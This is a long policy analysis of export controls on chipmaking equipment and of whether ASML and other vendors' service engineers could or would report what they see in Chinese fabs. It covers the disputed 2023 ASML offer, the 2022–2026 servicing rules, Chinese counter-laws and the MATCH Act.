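The main European reporting duty comes from *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), which requires exporters to notify the authorities if they know that goods outside the control list are meant for weapons of mass destruction, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or for illegally exported military equipment. Companies that provide technical help with listed goods have a matching duty, according to Hughes Hubbard's *The New EU Dual-Use Regulation Enters into Force*. But the regulation exempts the minimum help needed to install, maintain or repair an item that has an export licence, and much of a field engineer's work fits that description.

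These duties are even narrower for China. The EU has had an arms embargo on China since 1989, but the Dutch foreign ministry told Nieuwsuur that it is only a political declaration and doesn't meet the regulation's definition of an embargo. Dutch companies therefore don't have to report suspected military use in China, though they must report suspected use in weapons of mass destruction. The ministry added that companies often report military use anyway. Making AI chips does not trigger the duty.

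A dispute in December 2025 showed that sales of scanner parts can fall outside these rules. Reuters' *Leading Chip Equipment Maker ASML Sales Linked to Chinese Military* (2025) describes Nieuwsuur's report that ASML had sold parts to a subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group, an important supplier to the Chinese army. ASML didn't confirm the sales, and said the items on Nieuwsuur's list were older, generic parts and materials that needed no licence. The ministry said that some parts fall outside the controls even if a scanner can't work without them. In *ASML deserved better*, the China expert van der Lugt (2025) criticised the report for not identifying the parts or the systems they were for. An engineer who had fitted one of the parts could have identified both the part and the system, but if ASML's description was right, neither ASML nor the engineer had a duty to tell anyone.

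Licences give officials more leverage. The 2023 Dutch regulation, published in the government gazette (Staatscourant, 2023), covers advanced chipmaking machines and their software, technology and specially designed parts. The ministry says that exports for maintaining these machines have needed a licence from the start, and that it judges each application on the goods, the stated end use and the end user. The ministry could therefore ask what engineers saw on their last visit before it licenses parts for the next one.

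US export rules mostly set out when a company must stop work rather than when it must report. A company may not keep servicing a machine if it knows that someone has violated the rules with it, and "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability. The company can ask the Commerce Department for permission to continue, but it must disclose the violation to do so. Rules from 2024 also allow heavier penalties for a company that deliberately does not disclose a significant violation of its own. US controls, unlike the EU's duty to notify, cover the production of advanced chips in China, so an engineer's suspicion that a fab has moved to a finer process can determine whether the vendor needs a licence.

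In Japan, where Nikon and Canon are based, exporters need a licence for listed chipmaking equipment. They also need one for unlisted goods if they know of certain weapons uses or if the trade ministry tells them to apply. In October 2025, Japan extended these checks to more goods that could help make conventional weapons. As in the other two countries, a company with doubts about a job can often decline it rather than settle whether it needs a licence, in which case the government learns nothing and the engineer no longer visits the fab.

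### Four ways to report

In 2024 the US House Select Committee on the CCP sent five large toolmakers, including ASML, written questions about sales to China. ASML could choose whether to answer, according to *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)* (Dassen and Klever, 2024), a parliamentary question and the Dutch trade minister's reply. An answer would have been voluntary reporting, which is the quickest kind to arrange but also the easiest to stop.

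| Kind of reporting | Who decides | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | The vendor's managers | Needs no new law | The vendor can choose what to include, and may breach its contracts |
| Licence-required | The licensing authority | The vendor loses business if it refuses | Covers only machines that need licences; may conflict with Chinese law |
| Treaty-required | The states that join | Can make reporting legal in the fab's own country | The fab's owner knows what engineers will report |
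| Whistleblowing | The engineer | Avoids managers who want to hide something | The details may reveal who reported them |

Treaty-required reporting would be most useful for routine facts, such as each scanner's serial number and location. Whistleblowing is better suited to the rare case in which a manager at the vendor suppresses a report.

A 2023 Dutch law forbids employers to retaliate against whistleblowers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing. It could save a Dutch engineer's job, but it couldn't stop China from prosecuting the engineer. Anonymity wouldn't help much either, because if only two engineers have opened a particular scanner this year, its owner would suspect those two of writing any report about its wafer stage.

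### What Chinese law forbids

China's Data Security Law of 2021 addresses this kind of reporting most directly. Article 36 forbids organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval from the Chinese authorities. Serious violations can bring fines of up to 5 million yuan. Dutch Customs enforces export law, so it probably counts as a law enforcement body. It is less clear whether an international inspectorate does.

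Vendors can still send many ordinary records to their own headquarters. Rules that China issued in March 2024 exempt much everyday business data from security assessments, unless it contains personal information or "important data", which is information that could endanger national security or the economy if leaked. A work order for one broken pump would hardly count as important data, but a list of every immersion scanner in China, with its location and exposure count, might well count, even if each entry came from an ordinary work order.

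State secrets are a less predictable risk, because an engineer may not know that something is secret. In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years in prison over the sale of a commercial database of Chinese oil wells. Xue's supporters said the authorities had classified the data only after the sale. The database listed the location and condition of industrial equipment, as would a register of scanners. China revised its state secrets law in 2024 and added a vaguer category of "work secrets", meaning official information that isn't classified but could do harm if leaked.

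China's revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since July 2023, widened the definition of espionage beyond state secrets and intelligence to include illegally providing foreign organisations with other documents, data, materials or items "related to national security and interests". Investigators can inspect a suspect's electronic devices and stop the person from leaving the country. Because chipmaking is a national priority, an engineer couldn't safely treat the number of scanners in a fab as ordinary commercial information.

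China can also retaliate against the vendor. Its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids helping to carry out foreign measures that China considers discriminatory, and lets affected Chinese companies sue. Regulations of March 2025 list possible countermeasures, including bans on providing data to the target and limits on its staff's right to work in China. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 raised fines and widened the grounds for sanctioning foreign organisations that endanger Chinese networks. These changes could matter if a vendor passed on data it had collected remotely.

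TechInsights identified SMIC's 7 nm process by taking a chip apart. In October 2025 China put the company on its "unreliable entity list", which restricts dealings with foreign companies. TechInsights could keep buying Chinese chips through third parties and examining them in Canada, but a scanner vendor that China punished in the same way would lose its access to the fabs.

If China joined an agreement, it could authorise the reporting that these laws now forbid. Chinese officials would then probably want to see the reports before they left the country, which would give them time to remove something or prepare an explanation. Without China's consent, engineers could report only in secret, and the laws would still apply to them.

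### The disputed proposal of 2023

A version of the second arrangement may once have been discussed. Baazil and Koc (2025), two journalists who covered ASML for Bloomberg News, report in *De belangrijkste machine ter wereld* (The Most Important Machine in the World) that ASML offered to have its engineers pass information about Chinese customers to the United States. ASML denies this.

The fullest English account is 3DTested's *ASML allegedly offered to spy on China for the US*. According to this summary, the Netherlands agreed with the United States in January 2023 to stop exports of certain DUV scanners to China, starting in September and taking full effect in January 2024. Until then, under a gentlemen's agreement, ASML would ship only a limited number of scanners already under contract. The book alleges that Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, sold more than that. Mark Rutte,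 the Dutch prime minister, reportedly told Wennink that ASML was entering dangerous territory and that regaining Washington's trust was in the company's interest.

The United States also wanted to stop ASML from servicing scanners already in China. Wennink reportedly suggested that ASML instead keep servicing its Chinese customers and have its engineers report on developments inside those companies. The book quotes a senior US official saying that ASML could be "Washington's eyes and ears in China". That phrase is the official's description of the idea, and Wennink may have put it quite differently.

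ASML rejected the account in its *Statement relating to recent book publication* (20 November 2025), calling any reference to an offer to act on a government's behalf "not only factually incorrect but significantly misleading". It also denied that it would knowingly break an agreement with any government, and said it had warned the book's authors in writing before publication that some of their statements were highly inaccurate.

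Baazil and Koc say they spoke to more than a hundred people, nearly all on condition of anonymity, and that every important revelation rests on several sources from more than one side. ASML didn't cooperate with the book, but Baazil and Koc spoke independently to sources at the company. If they followed this sourcing rule, more than one person described the offer to them, and at least one of those people wasn't American. Readers can't check this because the sources are anonymous.

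*The U.S. reportedly wants the Netherlands to stop fixing advanced chipmaking tools* (Lim, 2024) gives some independent support for the background. It reported that Washington was pressing the Dutch to end servicing in China, so ASML did have something to bargain for. That would be a motive to make an offer, but it isn't evidence that ASML made one. American officials might also have had reasons to exaggerate, since a story like this would damage ASML's standing in China. Van der Lugt claims that Koc once admitted in private that the US government had deliberately leaked information behind some of Koc's ASML stories. This is one person's account of a conversation, and Van der Lugt doesn't identify this story as one of those based on leaks.

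ASML's denial is hard to weigh, because the company would have to deny the story even if it were true. Chinese customers would be unlikely to let its engineers in otherwise. ASML has also played down a sensitive subject involving China before. In 2018 its lawyers told a Californian court that former employees had stolen its software in "a plot to get technology for the Chinese government", according to an article republished by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The next year ASML publicly dismissed talk of a government conspiracy as "wide speculation" and blamed a handful of its own employees in Silicon Valley. The two statements aren't strictly contradictory, since lawyers argue for a client and the judge had told ASML to focus on the company it was suing, but they are a reason not to treat a public denial as conclusive.

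No public document shows that ASML made the offer or gives its wording. It is also unconfirmed whether the US government took it seriously, the Dutch government approved it, or any engineer heard about it. There is no public evidence that ASML's engineers ever reported on Chinese customers for the United States. The proposal would have differed from a treaty arrangement because one government would have received the information without the customers' consent. But if the account is accurate, senior people at ASML believed their engineers saw things in Chinese fabs that the US government would value.

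### Whether engineers would report what they know

ASML has a financial reason to keep its customers happy. It earned about €8.2 billion, a quarter of its revenue, from servicing and upgrading installed machines in 2025, according to the company. A parliamentary question to the Dutch government cites ASML's forecast that China's share of total revenue, about a third in 2025, would drop to about 20 percent in 2026. Even at the lower share, ASML would risk a lot of revenue by reporting a suspicious wafer stage there.

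The same money could encourage reporting if governments made reporting a condition of servicing. A vendor would then have to weigh the risk of losing its licence if it didn't report against the risk of losing the customer if it did. According to Baazil and Koc, ASML made its offer under roughly this kind of pressure. However, a vendor might report just enough to satisfy the licensing authority and avoid looking for anything worse.

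Customers can retaliate by keeping engineers out. A Chinese fab could ask for a different engineer, restrict visits to one bay or give more of the work to its own technicians. Beijing could do the same on a larger scale. A question in the Dutch lower house cites a September 2024 newspaper headline that Beijing was threatening to shut ASML out of the Chinese market (Tweede Kamer, 2024). The best-informed engineers would have the most access to lose, and an excluded engineer can't report anything new.

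ASML's local hires in China are always subject to Chinese law, including the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires organisations and citizens to cooperate with the intelligence services. Officials could therefore ask a local engineer to describe what the vendor wants to know, or to leave something out of a report. The engineer may have no safe way to refuse or to warn the vendor. Many routine reports from local staff would still be accurate because nobody had a reason to interfere, but their reports would be least reliable on the sensitive subjects that an agreement most needed to check.

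Moving local engineers abroad before interviewing them would help only a little, since their families might still be in China. For important findings, a treaty body would want a second source that didn't depend on the same people, such as the serial number on a returned part.

Vendors also risk theft by their own staff. In the Californian case, a former ASML engineer had copied all two million lines of source code for a program that corrects mask patterns, and destroyed evidence before the trial. Bloomberg's *How ASML’s big bet on China turned into headaches over data thefts* describes ASML's 2023 disclosure that another former employee had taken technical information, in a case with links to China. Vifflin's *Former ASML employee gets jail sentence for leaking tech files* reports that in July 2025 a Dutch court sentenced German Aksenov, who had worked at ASML and the chipmaker NXP, to three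 years in prison for sharing technology with a contact in Russia. Aksenov denied being a spy and could appeal.

These cases involved very few of ASML's more than 44,000 employees, so they are weak evidence of whether a typical engineer would report honestly. They are more relevant to keeping the reports safe. A database of what engineers had noticed in Chinese fabs would be an obvious target for theft, and a thief could learn which engineers had reported what. Vendors would have to limit access to it, which would make it harder for their analysts to connect one engineer's observation with another's.

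The engineers face the most serious risk, and they may face it even if they never agreed to report anything. In March 1992 Iran detained Hans Bühler, a salesman for the Swiss cipher machine maker Crypto AG, and accused him of spying. He spent about nine months in prison in Tehran. Crypto AG paid roughly $1 million for his release, then dismissed him and tried to recover the money. In 2020 the Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned Crypto AG for years and had rigged many of its machines without Bühler's knowledge.

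ASML's situation is different because nobody has shown that it works for an intelligence service. But Bühler went to prison because of what Iran suspected about his employer, and his innocence didn't protect him. If a vendor secretly agreed to pass on what its engineers saw, an engineer who knew nothing about the agreement could be in as much danger as one who did. Even an unconfirmed report of such an agreement might make officials suspicious of ordinary questions.

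When this happens, a foreign company may be able to find out very little. In a more recent case, Chinese authorities detained a Japanese employee of the drugmaker Astellas in Beijing in March 2023, shortly before he was due to return home. A Beijing court convicted him of espionage in July 2025 and sentenced him to three and a half years in prison. Japan's ambassador called the verdict extremely regrettable. China didn't publish the evidence, so outsiders can't judge whether he did what the court found, and other foreign staff can't tell from the case which conversations or documents to avoid.

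Service engineers have no diplomatic status, whereas an agreement could give formal inspectors legal protection. The safest arrangement would be for the vendor, with China's open acceptance, to send the same few facts about every scanner, such as its serial number, location and date of last service. Engineers would then not have to decide whether to report a customer, and the customer couldn't tell from a report which engineer had become suspicious. But the reports would leave out the strange wafer stage unless the agreed list also included replaced parts.

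## Which engineers were barred from Chinese fabs, 2022 to 2026

Engineers can report on a fab only while governments and customers let them work there. Since October 2022 the United States has kept its own toolmakers out of China's most advanced fabs, but the Netherlands and Japan still let theirs in. ASML's engineers can therefore still repair scanners in fabs that American companies have had to leave. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make them apply for licences to do this work and might end much of it.

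Reports about these rules often use "servicing" loosely. Repairing a scanner takes an engineer's labour and usually some mix of spare parts, software and technical information, and a government can restrict any of these separately. An engineer may be allowed into a fab but unable to finish a repair because a part needs a licence. A government can also ban sales of new scanners without affecting repairs to those already installed.

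### The American rule of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, published *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, which restricted both American products and American people. Under the part on products, companies need a licence to send a Chinese fab anything under US export jurisdiction, including new machines, spare parts, software and technical information, if they know it will help make advanced chips. "Advanced" meant processors at 16 or 14 nm and below, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nm and below, and flash memory with 128 or more layers.

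The part on people was more unusual because it restricted labour directly. It applied to any "US person", which includes US citizens, permanent residents, companies organised in the United States and anyone located there. A US person needed a licence to ship or service even a wholly foreign machine if the work would help make advanced chips in China. For some equipment, they also needed a licence if they couldn't find out what chips a fab made.

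If a Dutch-built scanner had broken down in an advanced Chinese fab that November, a Dutch engineer could have repaired it with a Dutch part, but an American colleague would have needed a licence to do the same job. A Dutch specialist working temporarily at ASML's support site in Oregon would also have needed one, even to give advice by telephone.

Under the rule, applicants could expect the Bureau of Industry and Security to refuse a licence unless the fab belonged to a company headquartered in the United States or certain friendly countries, in which case the bureau would consider the application individually. The bureau expected one main provision on people to produce only five extra licence applications a year, which suggests it thought most companies would stop the work rather than apply.

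The rule on people took effect on 12 October and covered only some fabs. That day, ASML told its US employees to stop serving all customers in China, directly or indirectly, until further notice, while it worked out which fabs the rule covered. The instruction applied to American citizens, green-card holders and foreigners living in the United States.

American toolmakers withdrew from Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's leading maker of flash memory, in the same week. The Wall Street Journal reported that KLA and Lam Research had stopped supporting machines already installed at YMTC, paused new installations and begun temporarily pulling out their staff there. Other reports said Applied Materials was withdrawing staff too. YMTC was making flash memory with 128 layers, exactly at the limit. Lam soon told investors that the restrictions would reduce its 2023 revenue by $2 billion to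 $2.5 billion, though that figure included lost sales of new machines.

KLA makes machines that inspect wafers, while Lam and Applied Materials mainly make machines that etch wafers or add material to them. None of the three makes scanners. ASML could still send engineers who weren't US persons to YMTC's scanners. A week later, ASML said it expected little direct effect on its 2023 shipments from the Netherlands. Most of its engineers in China are probably local hires, so the loss of American staff is unlikely to have left many scanners without service.

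The withdrawal from YMTC lasted. The United States put YMTC on its Entity List in December 2022, so suppliers needed a licence to send it any product under US jurisdiction. ChinaTalk's 2026 analysis *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* says that American toolmakers still can't service their machines in China's advanced fabs.

### Japanese and Dutch controls on machines

Japan and the Netherlands followed in 2023 with controls on equipment. On 23 July Japan added 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment to its control list, including some lithography machines. Exporters needed an individual licence to send this equipment to China, while the terms were easier for 42 friendlier countries and regions. The controls also covered related technology, so a repair that required sending restricted technical information could need a licence. But Japan did not bar its engineers from Chinese fabs, so a Nikon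 engineer could still repair a scanner there.

The Dutch controls took effect on 1 September 2023. They covered immersion scanners that can align one layer with another to within 1.5 nm, which in practice meant ASML's NXT:2000i and later models. ASML also needs Dutch licences for much of what it sends to maintain these scanners, but the controls don't forbid engineers from working on them.

ASML could ship scanners under its existing licences until the end of 2023. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024), published on 1 January, said that the Dutch government had recently withdrawn part of a licence to ship the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, which affected a few Chinese customers. The withdrawal blocked some shipments to China but did not stop engineers from working on scanners already there.

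### The exception for Americans at foreign companies

In October 2023 the United States relaxed its rule on people in response to industry complaints about the effect on Americans who worked for foreign companies, according to Orrick's *U.S. Expands China-Related Export Controls Regarding Semiconductors and Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). The new rule exempted individuals who work for companies headquartered in the United States or friendly countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. Since the change took effect in November 2023, an American employed by ASML has been able to service a Dutch scanner in an advanced Chinese fab without a US licence for the labour.

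The exemption covers individuals but not companies, so Lam and KLA, which are US persons themselves, can't avoid the rule by sending exempt employees. ASML's American subsidiaries, including the laser maker Cymer, presumably still need licences. The rule became stricter in other ways, extending the restrictions beyond China to other countries under US arms embargoes. JD Supra's *Hot Topics in International Trade* notes that its definition of servicing now included installation.

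Spare parts remained under separate rules. One control aims to stop China from building its own chipmaking machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), which answers companies' questions, says this control doesn't apply to a replacement part for a finished machine already running in a fab, but the exporter still has to check what the fab makes.

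An American pump for a scanner might therefore need no licence if the fab makes only older chips, but would need one if the fab is advanced. Many basic products aren't on the US control list, and exporters can generally send those to older fabs without a licence unless another restriction applies, such as an Entity List entry. If the exporter doesn't know how advanced the fab's chips are, sending a listed part may require a licence, so vendors have a reason to find out.

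The October 2023 rule also extended US control over new scanners. ASML said the rule restricted some of its mid-range immersion scanners, but only at "a limited number of advanced production facilities". The restricted models were the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which the Dutch controls did not yet cover.

### Servicing a scanner without US content

Peter Wennink, who ran ASML until April 2024, said the company could service some machines in China only without using US content. Every modern scanner contains American parts, but US law treats a part inside a foreign machine differently from the same part shipped separately.

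The United States generally claims control over a foreign-made machine bound for China only if controlled American parts make up more than 25 percent of its value. As an illustration, take a €60 million scanner that contains €9 million of such parts:

9 / 60 = 15 percent

Because the scanner is below the threshold for US content, ASML can sell it without a US licence, provided no other rule applies. If one of its American parts later fails, an American replacement counts as 100 percent US content, so ASML needs a US licence to send it to an advanced fab. A German or Dutch replacement wouldn't need a US licence, although it might need a Dutch one. Until November 2023, ASML also had to make such repairs without American engineers.

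ASML can't repair every machine this way. Cymer makes lasers in California, and an engineer with no licence for a Cymer part may have no substitute. ASML's engineers might then have access to the scanner but be unable to keep it running. A vendor that uses fewer American parts would be less restricted, so two scanners of similar quality in the same fab could differ considerably in how easy they are to maintain.

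The October 2023 rule removed the 25 percent threshold for the mid-range scanners bound for advanced fabs, unless the exporting country had an equivalent control. The US government could then regulate the sale of a scanner with any controlled American content. The Dutch government later regained control over these sales by adopting its own licensing requirement.

### The reported Dutch ban of 2024

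By early 2024 American officials were concerned that the Dutch controls did not cover scanners ASML had sold before the controls took effect. Lim reported that in April Washington sent a delegation to the Netherlands that included Alan Estevez, the official in charge of US export controls. Washington wanted the Dutch to order companies to stop servicing those scanners. The month before, it had also asked Japan to expand its controls. According to Baazil and Koc, ASML had offered to have its engineers report on Chinese customers as an alternative to such a ban. ASML denies making the offer.

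On 29 August 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Dutch government was about to give way and would not renew ASML's licences to maintain its most advanced immersion scanners in China and supply their spare parts. The licences would expire at the end of the year. *ASML faces more restrictions in China* (van Gerven, 2024) summarised the report.

The United States had reportedly threatened to act alone if the Netherlands and Japan refused. It could have used the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims control over some foreign goods made with American technology. The Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, said the day after the report that his government would take ASML's economic interests into account.

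On 7 September 2024, the Netherlands extended its licensing rules to the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, a different change from the one Bloomberg had described. ASML now applied to The Hague rather than Washington for licences to ship these scanners. The Dutch rules presumably also covered their specially designed parts and software, as they did for the newer models. The change mostly moved decisions from the US government to the Dutch government and did not forbid engineers to work in Chinese fabs.

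Washington didn't carry out its threat in December 2024 either. It expanded its control over foreign-made equipment for certain Chinese fabs that month but exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan. In April 2026, van Gerven wrote in *US bill targets ASML’s immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* that the Dutch government still allowed servicing and repair in China. According to ChinaTalk, ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron can service advanced machines even in fabs known to make advanced chips.

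The ban that Bloomberg's sources predicted therefore hadn't happened. The sources may have been right about what Dutch officials intended at the time, and the government may have refused or narrowed individual licences without announcing it. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Dutch and Japanese governments were still resisting American pressure to bar their engineers from restricted machines in China. That would make little sense if the Dutch had already ended the work in 2024.

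### What the MATCH Act would do to servicing

Members of both US parties introduced the MATCH Act in the House and Senate on 2 April 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) defines servicing broadly, to include installation, calibration, repair, testing, software updates, training, troubleshooting and the "transfer of industry best practices for maintenance". It also covers remote work, so an ASML specialist in Veldhoven could need a licence to diagnose a fault in Shanghai. Refusing the licence would end both site visits and remote data connections, and outsiders would lose both as sources of information.

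The House bill as introduced would have had the US government ask allies to require licenses for all servicing at "covered facilities" and to deny the applications. Covered facilities included any fab in China that makes advanced chips, except existing fabs that foreign companies own and run. They also included any facility that certain Chinese companies, including Huawei, Hua Hong and Chinese chip equipment makers, own or have ever owned, so an older fab that Hua Hong had sold years ago could have counted.

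A second provision called for countrywide controls on both sales and servicing of the most important equipment, including every immersion scanner, whatever its accuracy. An ordinary Chinese fab that makes chips for cars would also have lost the ASML engineers who service its immersion scanners. Foreign-owned fabs that existed when the bill became law would again have been exempt, including Samsung's plant in Xi'an and TSMC's in Nanjing.

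Allies would have had 150 days to comply, and US officials could have extended this once by up to 90 days. After the deadline, the United States would have had to impose the controls itself. The rules would have expired after five years.

The 2022 rule barred American engineers because they were American. The MATCH Act would instead apply to the machine and its location, so a Dutch or Chinese engineer would need a licence too. Covered items include any foreign product with any controlled American content, and any product that contains chips presumably made with American technology. Every scanner would meet that test. According to ChinaTalk, the United States could in theory fine a company that ignored the rules, seize its assets or cut it off from American technology.

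As introduced, the bill would restrict exports of all covered items to the listed fabs. Those items certainly include Cymer's lasers, and probably those of its Japanese competitor Gigaphoton, because of the chips inside. ChinaTalk describes the bill as unclear on whether the two companies could still deliver lasers if ASML's engineers had to stay away, but the text seems clearer than that. The greater uncertainty is how strictly officials would enforce the rule in Japan.

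Two weeks after introducing the bill, its House sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, offered a narrower version. Freifeld, who saw the draft, reported for Reuters that it dropped many of the restrictions but kept the countrywide limit on ASML's immersion scanners. It would also stop foreign companies from selling to fabs of SMIC, YMTC and the memory maker CXMT that the United States already barred from using American tools. Companies would still need licences to service machines in covered fabs, but officials would no longer have to follow a policy of refusing those licences.

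Later reports often overlook this last amendment and describe the bill as a servicing ban. In October, IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reported that the bill would end maintenance, software updates and spare parts for ASML's machines in China. Under the terms Freifeld described, ASML could apply to continue servicing them, and officials would decide. They might approve a safety repair but refuse an upgrade. If they refused nearly everything, the amendment would make little practical difference.

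The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, according to its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). In ChinaTalk's view, the House and Senate versions differ mainly in tone, with the Senate version putting more emphasis on incentives for allies. Supporters then looked for a way to get the bill through Congress before the end of the year.

### Support and opposition

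New export controls could become law as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three export-control measures to the bill. TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026) reported that by late August the MATCH Act was on track for inclusion and that Dutch officials were lobbying against it with limited prospects of success.

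Supporters want to slow China's production of advanced chips, but they also consider it unfair that American toolmakers lost their Chinese servicing business in 2022 while ASML and Tokyo Electron kept theirs. ChinaTalk says servicing in China brings in as much as 25 percent of an allied company's income. That is too high for ASML, which earned about a quarter of its revenue from servicing and upgrades worldwide, so China alone must account for less, though the fairness argument doesn't depend on the exact share.

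Opponents of a ban doubt it would stop the fabs. ChinaTalk points out that ASML's and Tokyo Electron's local engineers would stay in China if the companies left, and Chinese chipmakers could hire them directly, perhaps at higher salaries. Parts would be harder to get than people, particularly for scanners, because China is further behind in lithography than in etching or adding material.

The Dutch government objects mainly to another country making its decisions. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in November the Dutch foreign ministry called measures that reach beyond US borders "unacceptable between partners". The government would rather judge export licences case by case than accept a blanket ban, according to *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (IO+, 2026). It could still refuse licences for some repairs for its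 own reasons.

The European Commission has taken a similar position. On 30 November the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), an article on People's Daily Online, the website of the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" the same week. Japan's position is known mainly from Bloomberg's June report that it was resisting a ban on its engineers. Japan has reason to be concerned because the bill could affect Nikon and Canon as well as Tokyo Electron.

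ASML argues that the bill would speed up China's efforts to build its own machines. Zhang (2026) reported in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, repeated this in October. The argument is plausible but self-interested, and China is far from replacing its imports. TrendForce cites a target of about five Chinese-made immersion machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while China imported 95 DUV machines in 2025. Chinese toolmakers would also keep trying to build their own machines if the bill failed.

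The cost to ASML is harder to establish than the published figures suggest. According to IO+, Dassen said a full servicing ban could reduce revenue by 14 to 15 percent. On ASML's 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion, that would be:

0.14 × 32.7 ≈ €4.6 billion

0.15 × 32.7 ≈ €4.9 billion

But IO+ had earlier reported that ASML's service revenue at stake in China was usually estimated at $1 billion to $1.5 billion, with up to $9 billion in total Chinese sales at risk. Dassen's figure is too large to cover only servicing, so it probably includes lost machine sales.

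China's commerce ministry warned that the legislation would "severely disrupt" chip supply chains, according to The Next Web's *The US wants to cut off China’s chip equipment*. On 7 April 2026, five days after the bill's introduction, China issued regulations that allow it to retaliate against foreign laws that reach into its affairs. Companies that break Chinese contracts to comply with foreign sanctions could face heavy penalties. ASML might therefore violate Chinese rules by withdrawing its engineers or American rules by leaving them in place.

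On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip measures for the defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the three export-control bills needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Passage seemed close, but the text of the MATCH Act was still in dispute.

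Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, then said that the bill was too broad and might have to wait until 2027 if Congress couldn't amend it in time. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported this on 8 December and added that Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, was on his way to Washington for talks over the next two days. At that point the MATCH Act was not law, and ASML's engineers could still work in China under the existing rules.

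### Who could service what in December 2026

The table shows whether an engineer may do the work, assuming the customer allows it. "Advanced" follows the US definition, and "foreign-owned" fabs are those whose owners are headquartered in the United States or friendly countries. The entries cover labour, and also note where parts, software or technology need a Dutch or Japanese licence. American parts can need a separate US licence, whoever fits them. A vendor may also set stricter rules for its own staff. If the amended MATCH Act became law, work by ASML, Nikon and Canon in advanced Chinese-owned fabs would change from "allowed" to "licensed".

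| Vendor | Engineer | Advanced Chinese-owned fab | Older Chinese-owned fab | Foreign-owned fab in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Dutch, Chinese or other non-US person | Allowed; Dutch licence for controlled parts and software | Allowed; same Dutch licences | Allowed; same Dutch licences |
| ASML | US citizen or resident | Allowed since November 2023; barred without a US licence before that | Allowed | Allowed; US licence needed for advanced production before November 2023 |
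| Nikon and Canon | Japanese, Chinese or other non-US person | Allowed; Japanese licence for controlled goods and technology | Allowed; same Japanese licences | Allowed; same Japanese licences |
| Nikon and Canon | US citizen or resident | Allowed since November 2023; barred without a US licence before that | Allowed | Allowed; US licence needed for advanced production before November 2023 |
| KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials | Any nationality | Barred in practice; the US normally refuses licences | Generally allowed, unless the owner is on the Entity List | Licensed case by case for advanced production |

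## What outsiders can still see when vendor engineers leave

If the MATCH Act became law and officials refused most licences, ASML's engineers would leave China's advanced fabs, but the scanners would stay. IO+ reports that more than 300 ASML systems operate in China. @lithos_graphein, a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in lithography, puts the number of immersion scanners at about 350. ASML would know where those machines were on the last day of service but would have to guess what happened to them afterwards.

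### What the vendor stops learning

Records of where scanners are would stay accurate longer than records of how much they are used. An immersion scanner that an engineer saw in its bay in the week before the engineers left is probably still there a year later, but nobody could work out from its last exposure counter reading how much the fab had printed since.

The vendor would also lose its warning signs. At present, ASML has some reason to look more closely at a customer that drops its service contract. After a ban, nobody would have a contract, so an owner who had moved a scanner would look the same as one who hadn't. Unfamiliar parts would also be less suspicious, since every fab would have to find parts elsewhere.

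Relocations are a particular problem. ASML hears beforehand about the moves it helps with, but under a ban chipmakers would have to train their own crews. A crew trained for ordinary moves could later move a scanner in secret.

The engineers' contact with the fab's staff would end the day they left. Resident engineers pick up things that no database contains, such as a remark about work for the building next door. If service resumed some years later, new engineers would have to rebuild relationships with the staff.

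The vendor could limit the loss of information by recording every machine's serial number, position and counter reading before it left. American toolmakers had little time for this in October 2022, when they began pulling staff out of YMTC within days of the new rule. The MATCH Act as introduced would give allies 150 days, enough for several rounds of monthly maintenance. But customers would guess why the engineers were recording these details, and some might cancel the visits.

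### What it might still learn

Customers would probably keep asking ASML for parts for a while. Even from an order it has to refuse, ASML can identify the model and get some idea of the fault. But a chipmaker gains nothing from orders it knows ASML will refuse, and would soon turn to dealers. Outsiders might see more under the narrower draft of the bill, because officials could grant licences and owners would still have a reason to apply. If each application had to name the site, the machine and the part, the US government might learn more than it does now from repairs that need no American licence.

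A bad enough breakdown might also lead an owner to ask for help. One unconfirmed example is the story that Chinese engineers broke an ASML scanner while trying to copy it. Climateer Investing's *China reportedly caught reverse-engineering ASML’s DUV lithography* (2025) reproduces an Asia Times report that quotes a post on X by Brandon Weichert, an editor at The National Interest. According to Weichert, ASML sent technicians, who found out on site what had happened. If a ban had kept them from going, ASML would have known only that a customer had a broken machine.

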